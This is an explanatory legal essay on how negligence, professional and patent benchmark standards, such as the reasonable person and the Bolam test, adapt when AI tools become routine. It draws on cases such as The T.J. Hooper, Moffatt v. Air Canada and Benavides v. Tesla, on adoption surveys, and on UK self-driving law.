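# Legal standards based on human ability when AI assistance is routine

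## Why the law measures conduct against an imagined human

Many legal tests measure a real person's conduct against that of an imagined one, the benchmark person. To decide whether a driver was careless or an invention deserves a patent, a court compares the facts with what a suitable human would have known, done or noticed in the same position. Judges and legislators created most of these standards when only a human could read a contract or an X-ray, so they had no reason to say whether the reader had help. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that reading, in some occupations every day. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the benchmark person also has AI.

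AI poses particular problems for four of the people the law uses as benchmarks. The reasonable person is used to judge everyday carelessness. The competent professional is used to judge doctors, lawyers and other experts. English law does this through the Bolam test, which clears a professional whose practice a responsible body of peers would accept. Patent law uses the skilled person, an imagined ordinary practitioner in a technical field. The most recent benchmark is the human reviewer in rules on automated decisions, whose involvement must be "meaningful" or the law treats the decision as made by the machine alone.

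The reasonable person and the competent professional are both standards in negligence, the branch of law that lets people recover compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. A claimant must prove four things. First, the defendant must have owed her a duty to take care, as drivers do to other road users. Second, the defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than the law requires, a level called the standard of care. Third, the breach must have caused the harm, and fourth, the harm must be a loss that the law compensates, such as an injury or lost money. Courts use the benchmark person mainly to decide breach, but also to decide causation, because they must work out what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. A doctor who was wrong not to use an AI tool still owes no compensation for a missed tumour if the tool would have missed it too.

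### Why courts do not simply judge the actual person

Measuring conduct against an imagined person holds everyone to the same standard. If a court asked only whether the defendant did his honest best, a driver with poor judgement would owe only the care that his judgement allowed, and a pedestrian's right to compensation would depend on who happened to hit her. A common standard also lets people work out beforehand what the law will expect of them, since a careful driver's stopping distance is the same whatever the temperament of the person at the wheel. Courts also do not have to determine a defendant's state of mind, because they can rely on evidence of speed, light and distance instead of a claim to have tried hard, which nobody can check.

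Patent lawyers rely on similar reasoning. In *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, Traficonte and Armstrong (2024) describe the skilled person as an "ideal, imagined agent" used to keep the analysis free of the personal impressions of examiner, judge and litigant. They quote a US appeals court that in 1987 included the skilled person and the reasonable man among the "ghosts in the law". They add that this approach produces consistency, "at least in theory".

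Measuring conduct against an imagined person causes some unfairness to individuals, because a clumsy driver who tried as hard as anyone is still liable. It is also difficult in practice, because judges must decide what the imagined person knows, how skilled he is, how much time he has and what equipment he can use. Most equipment is uncontroversial. No court asks what total an accountant could have reached in her head, because courts assume she has a calculator. AI is harder to include in this way because it takes over some of the noticing and judging that the standard is meant to measure.

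### What people do and what they ought to do

A benchmark person can represent either what people ordinarily do or what they ought to do. The two are usually similar enough that courts need not choose between them, but a new tool makes them diverge.

Suppose a man looks over his shoulder, backs his car out of a driveway and hits a neighbour's dog lying just behind the bumper, where no mirror reaches. If few cars have reversing cameras, he has taken as much care as ordinary drivers do, so he meets a benchmark of ordinary conduct. He might still fall short of a benchmark of proper conduct if the danger was serious enough, and a camera cheap enough, that he should have had one. Some courts weigh the danger against the cost of the precaution using a cost-benefit formula.

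Later, when nearly every car has a camera, drivers have come to trust the screen, and many no longer turn round. Ordinary conduct has improved in one way, because the screen shows the dog, but it has got worse in another, because a driver who watches only the screen can miss a cyclist approaching from the side, outside the lens's view. Proper conduct would be to check the screen and look over the shoulder. So ordinary conduct can fall short of proper conduct both early on, when people are slow to adopt a tool, and later, when they rely on it too much.

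Legal tests differ in how much they depend on what people actually do and how much on what they should do. In the American patent law term "person having ordinary skill in the art", "ordinary" refers to what practitioners can in fact do, while "reasonable" in negligence law refers to what people should do. Professional custom, meaning what competent members of a profession normally do, falls between the two because courts sometimes treat it as evidence of proper care and sometimes as proof. A survey showing that 80% of a profession uses an AI tool would therefore be good evidence in court of ordinary conduct, but it would not settle whether those professionals are being careful.

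A benchmark of ordinary conduct can also become outdated without anyone intending it. The benchmark in patent law is still a single practitioner skilled mainly in one field, although Traficonte and Armstrong show from patent data that groups now produce most inventions. They think this probably leads to too many patents, because a mixed team would find many inventions obvious that a lone expert would not. The gap between the benchmark and actual practice opened over decades through ordinary changes in how companies organise research.

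### Three benchmarks and one long contract

A legal system can respond to AI in three ways. An AI-equipped benchmark assumes that the imagined human uses the AI tools normal for the task. An unaided benchmark stays at what a human can do without AI. A machine benchmark measures conduct against what an AI system itself would have done, rather than against a human.

Suppose a lawyer's client is about to sign a 200-page supply contract and wants to know whether the price is fixed. On page 160, inside a definition, one sentence lets the supplier raise the price every year without limit. The lawyer tells the client that the price is fixed, the client signs, and the price doubles. Lawyers already use AI for contract review, as Main (2026) notes in *Can law schools learn from computer science programs*, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) lists it among the uses with double-digit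 growth since the previous year. Whether the lawyer was careless depends on the benchmark used to judge her and on how she came to make the mistake.

| Benchmark | She read with care, without AI, and missed a clause that the usual tool flags | She relied on the tool's report, which omitted a clause that a careful reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No breach, if careful readers could also miss it | Breach |
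| AI-equipped | Breach, if running the tool is normal for this task | Breach, if careful users still read the price terms themselves |
| Machine | Breach | No breach |

The machine benchmark is therefore the strictest of the three in some cases but not in others. Under it, a careful lawyer loses if she misses a problem that only the software would have caught, while a lawyer who never opened the document wins if the software would have missed the problem too. A legislature could prevent the second result by requiring both ordinary human care and the machine's performance, but neither a person nor a machine could meet that standard alone. The machine benchmark also gives lawyers much less notice of what the law requires, and providing that notice was a justification for using a benchmark person. A lawyer cannot know what a system would have flagged unless she runs it, and the answer may change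 with the version of the software or the wording of her request.

A benchmark based on unaided human ability is easier to know in advance, but it leaves the client with a loss that a few minutes of computing might have prevented. It may also become difficult to apply. If lawyers stop reading long contracts without AI, their ability to do so will fade (deskilling), and courts will have to guess what an unaided lawyer would once have found.

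The AI-equipped benchmark would have courts treat AI as they have treated the calculator. In *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (Physicians Practice, 2026), the attorneys Olivia Osburn and Robert Botkin suggest that a clinician whose care was once reasonable without AI may now face a standard that assumes AI-assisted care. The benchmark is still a human with limited time and a duty to think. Its weakness is that somebody has to prove what is "normal".

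### When a tool counts as routine

People call a tool routine in at least three senses. It may be available, so that someone in the defendant's position could have obtained it. It may be in common use, so that most of the defendant's peers use it for the same task. Or its use may be expected, so that clients, employers or regulators would consider it a lapse not to use it.

Many more US employees have AI available at work than use it regularly. In August 2026, 49% said their organisation had integrated AI, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). While 53% used it in their own job at least a few times a year, only 32% did so a few times a week or more, and 16% daily. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that users often say they spend less time searching and writing. Young lawyers show the same gap between access and use. *A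 significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) covers a survey of 1,302 Americans who finished law school in 2022. Of these, 48% used AI at work frequently or occasionally, 22% never did, and 30% rarely used it even when they had the tools. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports the same 30% figure among 409 Canadian graduates.

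Estimates of how common AI use is among lawyers vary with the surveyor and the respondents. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its figure on more than 700 respondents. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, based on a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, puts adoption at 94%, but the company sells AI tools to lawyers. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. The Texas figure probably deserves the most weight because the bar association has no product to sell, but it covers every kind of AI use. The most common purpose was legal research, at 53%, which is weak evidence that lawyers normally run a contract through AI before advising on it.

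It is also unclear which AI tool the benchmark lawyer would have. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 30% use the leading specialist legal product. But Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details of their technology used legal-specific AI in 2025. If the specialist product would have caught the clause on page 160 and the chatbot would not, a court would have to decide which tool the benchmark lawyer has before it could apply the standard.

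Expected use is the hardest to measure. In October, *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) covered a survey which found that clients are pressing both law firms and in-house lawyers to adopt AI. The survey was by DISCO, a legal software company with an interest in that finding. Meanwhile, 59% of the Texas attorneys who choose not to use AI gave ethical concerns as a reason, so many of them seem to consider abstaining the careful choice.

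The headline figure for doctors' use of AI omits most of what a court would need to know. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February, reports that 81% use AI or are aware of it in their practice. That total includes 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered; 72% had adopted at least one use in their work. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%. On these figures, a court would find that American doctors commonly use AI but do not commonly diagnose with it.

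Most American businesses still do not use AI. In early December, Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported the latest Census Bureau reading, in which 25.0% of establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. At the start of May, the national figure was 19.8% and the retail figure was around 14%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A count of firms understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI, because large employers adopt it more readily. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment.

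Because AI use is so uneven, the law's imagined person will gain AI at different times in different occupations. In Gallup's figures, daily use is 44% in technology, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the seven industries that use it least. A judge could sensibly assume that a lawyer at a large firm has AI available when she reads a supply contract, and that a shop manager reading the same contract does not. The date also matters, because courts generally judge conduct by the standards of the time it took place, which may be years before the trial. About 70% of Texas lawyers worked without AI in 2024, compared with 38% by 2026.

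## The reasonable person in everyday negligence

The standard of care for people with no special training goes back to *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove, a farmer, had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned him that the stack was dangerous. He replied that he would "chance it", and made a sort of chimney through the hay. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his best judgement and should not have to pay for lacking a better one. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this, because a rule that followed each person's own judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

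Lawyers call this the objective standard. Under it, the court made no allowance for Menlove's poor sense of danger, and a court today would make none for a defendant's poor grasp of software. Courts do consider the defendant's circumstances, including what he has had the chance to learn. Menlove had heard the warnings, and a prudent man who had heard them would have pulled the stack down. A warning from a machine should count in the same way. If a farmer ignores a phone alert that his hay is overheating, a court can ask what a prudent person with that phone would have done, even if hardly any other farmers have the app. It is harder to decide whether a farmer who never installed the app was negligent.

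### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Whether he should have installed it depends on how much trouble a prudent person would take to avoid a given danger. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, omitting a precaution is careless when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). In that case, a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk, and the man employed to look after it had been away for 21 hours. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

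Few precautions remove a danger completely, so the comparison has to use the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. If P₀ is the probability without it and P₁ the probability with it, omitting it is careless when:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose a man hires a small digger to put up a fence, and has a 1% chance of cutting a buried cable and causing his neighbours $50,000 of damage. An AI tool that compares utility maps with photographs of the ground would lower the chance to 0.6%. This would reduce the expected damage from $500 to $300, a saving of $200 each time he digs.

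| Price of the tool per use | Cost of false alarms per use | Total burden | Saving | Digging without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | $500 | $200 | Defensible |
| $5 | $0 | $5 | $200 | Careless |
| $5 | $250 | $255 | $200 | Defensible |

If the tool wrongly reported a cable one time in four, and each mistake cost $1,000 in extra hire and hand digging, false alarms would cost $250 per use on average. A prudent person may therefore choose not to use a tool even if it catches many real dangers.

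A court that used the full 1.0% chance of damage, instead of the reduction in that chance, would calculate a saving of $500 and wrongly blame a man who refused to pay $300 to save $200. The formula also applies to checks that people stop doing once they have a tool. Suppose the 0.6% chance assumes that the man still phones the cable company, and the chance is 0.9% if he doesn't. Skipping the call saves him ten minutes but adds $150 of expected damage, so he is careless to skip it, however good the tool is.

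In real cases, few defendants know the probability of an accident. Perhaps only the tool's maker could estimate a drop of 0.4 percentage points, and its tests may have been on ground unlike this garden. Judges and juries mostly weigh the factors in words, not numbers. The formula is still a good guide to which facts matter, and it does not count how many other people use the tool.

### Tugs without radios

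Hand had made that point about popularity fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Radios were not yet customary, and Hand accepted that only one company supplied them to its tugs, but he still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what counts as reasonable care.

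*The T.J. Hooper* is the best authority for a claimant who argues that someone should have used AI before most people did. A radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and missing a forecast could lead to the loss of a vessel. If an AI check is similarly cheap compared with the harm it could prevent, as the $5 tool is when it raises no false alarms, it is no defence that the neighbours also dig without it. The tool's availability can then be enough to create a duty to use it. Courts have traditionally given more weight to professional custom, so the argument is harder to make against a doctor than against a tug owner.

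In some ways, the comparison with radio makes AI look better than it is. The receiver passed on a forecast that meteorologists had made, and a master who believed a wrong one usually lost only some time in port. An AI tool generates the advice it delivers, so it can introduce errors of its own. It is also harder to prove that using AI would have prevented the harm. The tugs that took shelter were good evidence of what a radio would have achieved that day. A claimant who blames someone for not using AI has to reconstruct what a particular version would have answered if asked.

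### Errors the user cannot see

People who do adopt a tool face the opposite complaint, that they should have noticed when it was wrong. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that negligence law can deal with this. He focuses on "decision-assistance" AI, which makes recommendations that a person then acts on, in areas such as medical diagnosis, investment advice and partly automated cars.

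His argument starts from the rule that people are negligent only for harm they could have avoided by taking more care. Developers build many of these tools to find patterns that humans cannot, so a user often has no independent way to tell an error from an insight. An attentive user could spot some errors, but people cannot easily sustain that attention. And if it was sensible to use the tool, the user was not careless in using it. The technology is still statistically certain to make errors, but the people injured by them have no careless user to sue. A court could avoid this by making users pay for every error, but that would be strict liability, which is liability without fault.

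Selbst accepts that the rule about avoidable harm generally holds but has exceptions. Menlove may have been incapable of better judgement, and he still paid. Every driver's attention lapses now and then, yet a driver whose lapse ends in a crash is liable. Scholars call these exceptions pockets of strict liability. Selbst thinks the law tolerates them because they are small, and that AI could make such accidents frequent enough for the exceptions to become the normal case. As evidence, he cites some carmakers' plans to skip cars that drive themselves but hand control back to the driver when they get into difficulty.

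Whether an error is visible depends on the tool. Selbst distinguishes systems that copy a human ability from systems that try to exceed one. Anyone watching can see that a car has failed to recognise a bus. But if an AI system recommends a personalised treatment and the patient gets worse, it may be impossible to tell, even in hindsight, whether the recommendation was a mistake, because another treatment might have been worse. Selbst was writing before chatbots became common, and many of the answers people now seek from them are easy to check. A user can check a filing deadline on the official page and a summary of a lease against the lease itself.

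Better design can also expose errors. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths whose developers had made its reasoning readable. They found that it rated asthma patients as lower risk, probably because those patients sought help early and got emergency treatment. A doctor who could see this would know to disregard that rule. If the model had instead linked pneumonia with skin cancer, Selbst adds, the doctor would not have known what to think.

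Selbst does not go so far as to say that AI errors are legally unforeseeable. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would foresee the general kind of harm, and anyone using a diagnostic tool can foresee a wrong diagnosis, even if she cannot foresee which diagnosis will be wrong. Arguing that the error was a surprise will therefore seldom help a defendant. A better defence is that no reasonable check would have exposed that particular error.

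The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, puts that defence in terms of Hand's formula. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects what doctors cannot see, then the burden of checking its output by eye "effectively approaches infinity". That is right about checking by eye, but the hospital could take less burdensome precautions, such as ordering a second scan or forbidding staff to act on the tool's report alone. A claimant only has to identify one precaution that would have worked without being too burdensome.

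Selbst's claim about attention is strongest for cars. People are bad at watching a system that needs nothing from them and then suddenly taking over. The research he cites suggests that staying alert this way is extraordinarily hard, though possible. A court could require that effort from anyone who chooses such a car, or require only what an average driver can manage. Selbst considers both positions defensible, though the strict rule would discourage people from using the technology and the lenient one would leave more victims without compensation.

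Selbst's argument is weakest where it treats the decision to use AI as settled by the time an error appears. Courts often find carelessness in an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but he is liable for continuing to drive when he felt drowsy. Similarly, a person may be careless in giving a tool a task outside its limits or in ignoring its repeated warnings. People also decide whether to use AI with each new task, so using it can be reasonable for one task and careless for the next. Selbst's argument still holds when someone is harmed by an undetectable error in a good tool that was used sensibly. The injured person has no negligence claim against the user and must seek compensation from the manufacturer or an insurer.

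### What an ordinary person may rely on

Many people who act on AI output are using a tool they came across on a company's website, not one they chose. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this.

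When the airline refused him the reduced rate, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied responsibility for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a company's website against another.

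The decision binds no other court, and its facts favoured the customer. Air Canada wrote the policy and chose the chatbot, so it was much better placed than Moffatt to ensure that the chatbot stated the policy correctly. If he had asked a general chatbot about Air Canada's fares, he would have had good reason to check the airline's own page.

Reasonable care also depends on the stakes. Moffatt risked several hundred dollars of his own money, but someone who asks a chatbot which cleaning products he can safely mix, and then scrubs a shared stairwell with the mixture, risks harming his neighbours' lungs. Reading the labels takes half a minute, so by Hand's formula he is careless to rely on the chatbot alone.

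### Drivers who stop watching

The law on ordinary people who share a task with a machine is most developed for driving. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers within the lane and controls speed while the driver remains in charge. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

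Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence before trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds' travel at that speed. He knew the car would not stop at stop signs but believed it would stop for a parked car. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake.

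Whether the benchmark driver has AI makes little difference in McGee's case. A careful driver watches the road even when using Autopilot, because the system requires it. Selbst's point about invisible errors does not help McGee either, since he only had to look up.

The point about attention fits McGee better. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. The US road safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". It is less clear that Autopilot caused this particular lapse, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that people also reach for phones in ordinary cars and that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot.

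On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are compensatory, and together they equal Tesla's 33% share of the losses, which the jury valued at about $129 million.

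Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The case was still pending when business groups filed their own brief that month, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

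The claims against Tesla concerned product liability, so the verdict does not define the reasonable driver. It shows that a jury can blame the same crash on both a careless person and a badly designed machine. It may have mattered that Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts their case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

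The appeal has also revived the argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to monitor the driver, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written for business groups that support Tesla, replies that none of this was industry custom in 2019. It adds that the extra braking could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist and cause rear-end collisions.

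Florida has its own tests for defective products, but the argument about custom would not have persuaded Hand. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with both a driver-monitoring camera and road restrictions since 2017, much as one company had supplied its tugs with radios. The argument about phantom hazards is stronger because false alarms are part of the burden in Hand's formula, but it applies to only one of the three features.

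### The careful and competent driver

British law will set out, before any crash happens, when the person in a self-driving car is responsible for how it drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise cars that drive themselves safely and legally. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives, so she cannot be prosecuted if it runs a red light. This immunity covers only criminal offences. A separate 2018 statute governs compensation for victims and makes the car's insurer pay first.

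The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand", a signal for the person to take over, and the time for responding runs out. She is then responsible for the driving again. However, if the car has already put her in difficulty, she stays protected unless, after taking over, she drives less well than a careful and competent driver would. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to use the feature where the government has not authorised it. McGee could not have claimed the immunity, because Autopilot needs constant supervision.

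Parliament has also created a new legal standard, the "competent and careful user". It will be an offence to use a self-driving car if such a user would have found it obvious, when switching on the self-driving feature, that the car's condition made this dangerous. If someone dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The standard is based on skill in deciding when to hand a task to a machine, and it applies when the user is probably paying attention.

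This deals with much of Selbst's concern about attention, because nobody has to supervise a machine that rarely makes mistakes. The remaining difficulty is the handover, when a person who has stopped watching must quickly work out what is happening on the road and take control.

Section 2 of the Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed that the cars need only match these drivers. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would probably delay cars that could save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met it. Its draft leaves the safety of handovers to other rules.

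A careful driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Suppose careful drivers do nine-tenths of all driving and cause 2 injury crashes per million miles, while other drivers cause 22. The average is then 4. An automated car that causes 3 would be safer than the average driver but would fail the British standard.

For this reason, the best evidence so far does not settle whether automated cars meet that standard. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi operator, that found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The department concludes that current cars outperform an "average human driver". The rules on the user-in-charge were not in force when Parliament passed the Act, and the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of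 2027 as the target for the remaining legislation.

### Abbott's reasonable computer

British law measures the machine against a human. In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) proposes doing the same at first, but later measuring humans against machines. In his example, a crane drops a steel frame on a passer-by because of a mistake about where to put it. The victim must prove carelessness if a human operator made the mistake, but Abbott argues that the manufacturer is strictly liable if a computer made it. Manufacturers therefore face more liability than human operators even when their machines are safer, which discourages them from automating.

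Abbott proposes that a manufacturer should escape strict liability if it proves that its computer is safer than a person. The victim would then have to show that the computer did something that would be careless if a person did it, and the manufacturer would pay if the victim succeeded. Victims could also challenge the manufacturer's proof of safety. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

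He is less clear about which human the computer must outperform. In his summary it is a "reasonable person", but his detailed rule requires only that the computer be "safer on average than a person". The car with 3 crashes per million miles passes the detailed rule, but on British reasoning it should fail the reasonable person test.

Abbott agrees that a machine benchmark, once accepted, would eventually apply to people as well. Critics could raise this as an objection, but he calls it the most important implication of his argument. Once computers are safer than people and it is practical to substitute them, he would judge a human defendant by what a computer would have done.

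Suppose a child steps into the road 80 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 110 feet to stop, while a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs about 55. Courts today would not call the driver careless, but he would be liable under Abbott's rule. Abbott would still allow people to drive, but at their own peril. As computers improved, human drivers would become liable for practically all the harm they caused.

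Abbott considers this consistent with the objective standard, which already holds some people liable for falling short of a level they cannot reach. But Tindal's level was ordinary prudence, which most people can manage. Humans cannot react in 0.2 seconds however careful they are, so the rule would work mainly as a charge on driving. Like any machine benchmark, it would also excuse a careless human wherever the computer does badly. Abbott imagines, for example, a self-driving car that is safer overall but worse at avoiding white cars.

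Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that drastic proposals to replace conventional liability are "ahistorical" and unnecessary for protecting accident victims. Hand's formula supports him because it can encourage people to use safer machines while keeping the human benchmark. A driver who cannot react like a computer may still be able to let one drive. If her car has a proven self-driving feature, the burden of using it is only pressing a button, and driving herself on a road where the feature is much safer may be careless. If she would have to buy a new car to get the feature, the burden is tens of thousands of dollars, and a court could reasonably excuse her for driving the old one with care.

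## When a professional may be careless for not using AI

Judges and jurors know roughly what driving involves, so they can decide for themselves whether a driver should have switched on a safer automated driving system. They are less able to judge a radiologist, a doctor who reads medical scans, because they do not know how faint a tumour looked or how often the software raises false alarms. Courts therefore ask other members of the profession what proper care requires.

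### How much weight courts give to peers

Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The test comes from the judge's directions to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital in 1954. His doctors gave him no relaxant drug and nobody held him down, and the convulsions badly injured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the jury cleared the hospital.

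A responsible body can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted a group of about 11 specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than 1,000 surgeons in their wider fields. A doctor who works without AI therefore does not have to show that most of her colleagues do the same.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had trouble breathing in hospital, and the doctor on call did not come. The hospital argued that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and an expert defended that choice. The judges accepted the defence, but they required experts to have weighed the risks of a practice against its benefits. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that this allows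 a claimant to argue that new technology has made a professional consensus out of date.

In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal applied the check to a case in which a doctor had not used a machine. A family doctor visited a man who was still unwell eight days after a head injury, and left him at home instead of sending him back to hospital for tests. The man had a bleed inside his skull, which disabled him. An expert defended the decision because such bleeds are rare. The family doctor had no scanner, but the court still upheld a finding of negligence because the possible harm was so grave and a hospital with a scanner could easily have examined the man.

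Lawyers can also be negligent even when they follow common practice. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a Hong Kong firm had followed the usual local practice of handing over a lender's money in return for another solicitor's promise to send the property documents. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council found the firm negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

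American courts have traditionally left more to professional custom. A patient must show that her doctor departed from what the average competent physician in the field would have done. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, describes how for many years courts applied a "locality rule" that compared doctors only with others in their own community, and few doctors would testify against a colleague. The locality rule has weakened, but many states still protect a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession.

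*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the famous exception. Barbara Helling saw two eye doctors for years about irritation that they blamed on her contact lenses. They did not test the pressure in her eyes until 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent anyway, quoting *The T.J. Hooper*, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

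Critics of *Helling* can point out that the court considered only the cost of testing one patient. If a test cost $5, doctors would spend $125,000 to find each case, besides the cost of following up false alarms. Washington's legislature tied the standard of care to the skill of other practitioners by statute the next year, though the state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that the *Helling* rule had survived. Most other states have not followed *Helling*, but it remains the best American authority for a patient who argues that a doctor should have used AI before the rest of the profession did.

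### The Taskforce's three examples

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which covers professionals who fail to use AI as well as those who use it badly. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology business. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge for civil cases in England and Wales. The project began in December 2024, when the Taskforce set up a subcommittee (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). A public consultation followed in January and February 2026 (5RB, *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*).

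The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. English judges have directly adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. The statement is therefore best read as well-placed lawyers' prediction of how judges will apply the existing rules.

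The Taskforce would ask whether a reasonable professional "of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used AI for the task. Courts would decide this using expert evidence and any guidance from professional bodies. The Taskforce expects the answer to change as competent professionals adopt tools that were once rare. It consulted Ryan Abbott, among other experts, but did not adopt his proposal to judge people by what a computer would have done. It still compares the professional with a human, who is assumed to use AI wherever competent peers would.

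Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the Taskforce's three examples:

- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which humans could not practically review one by one.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

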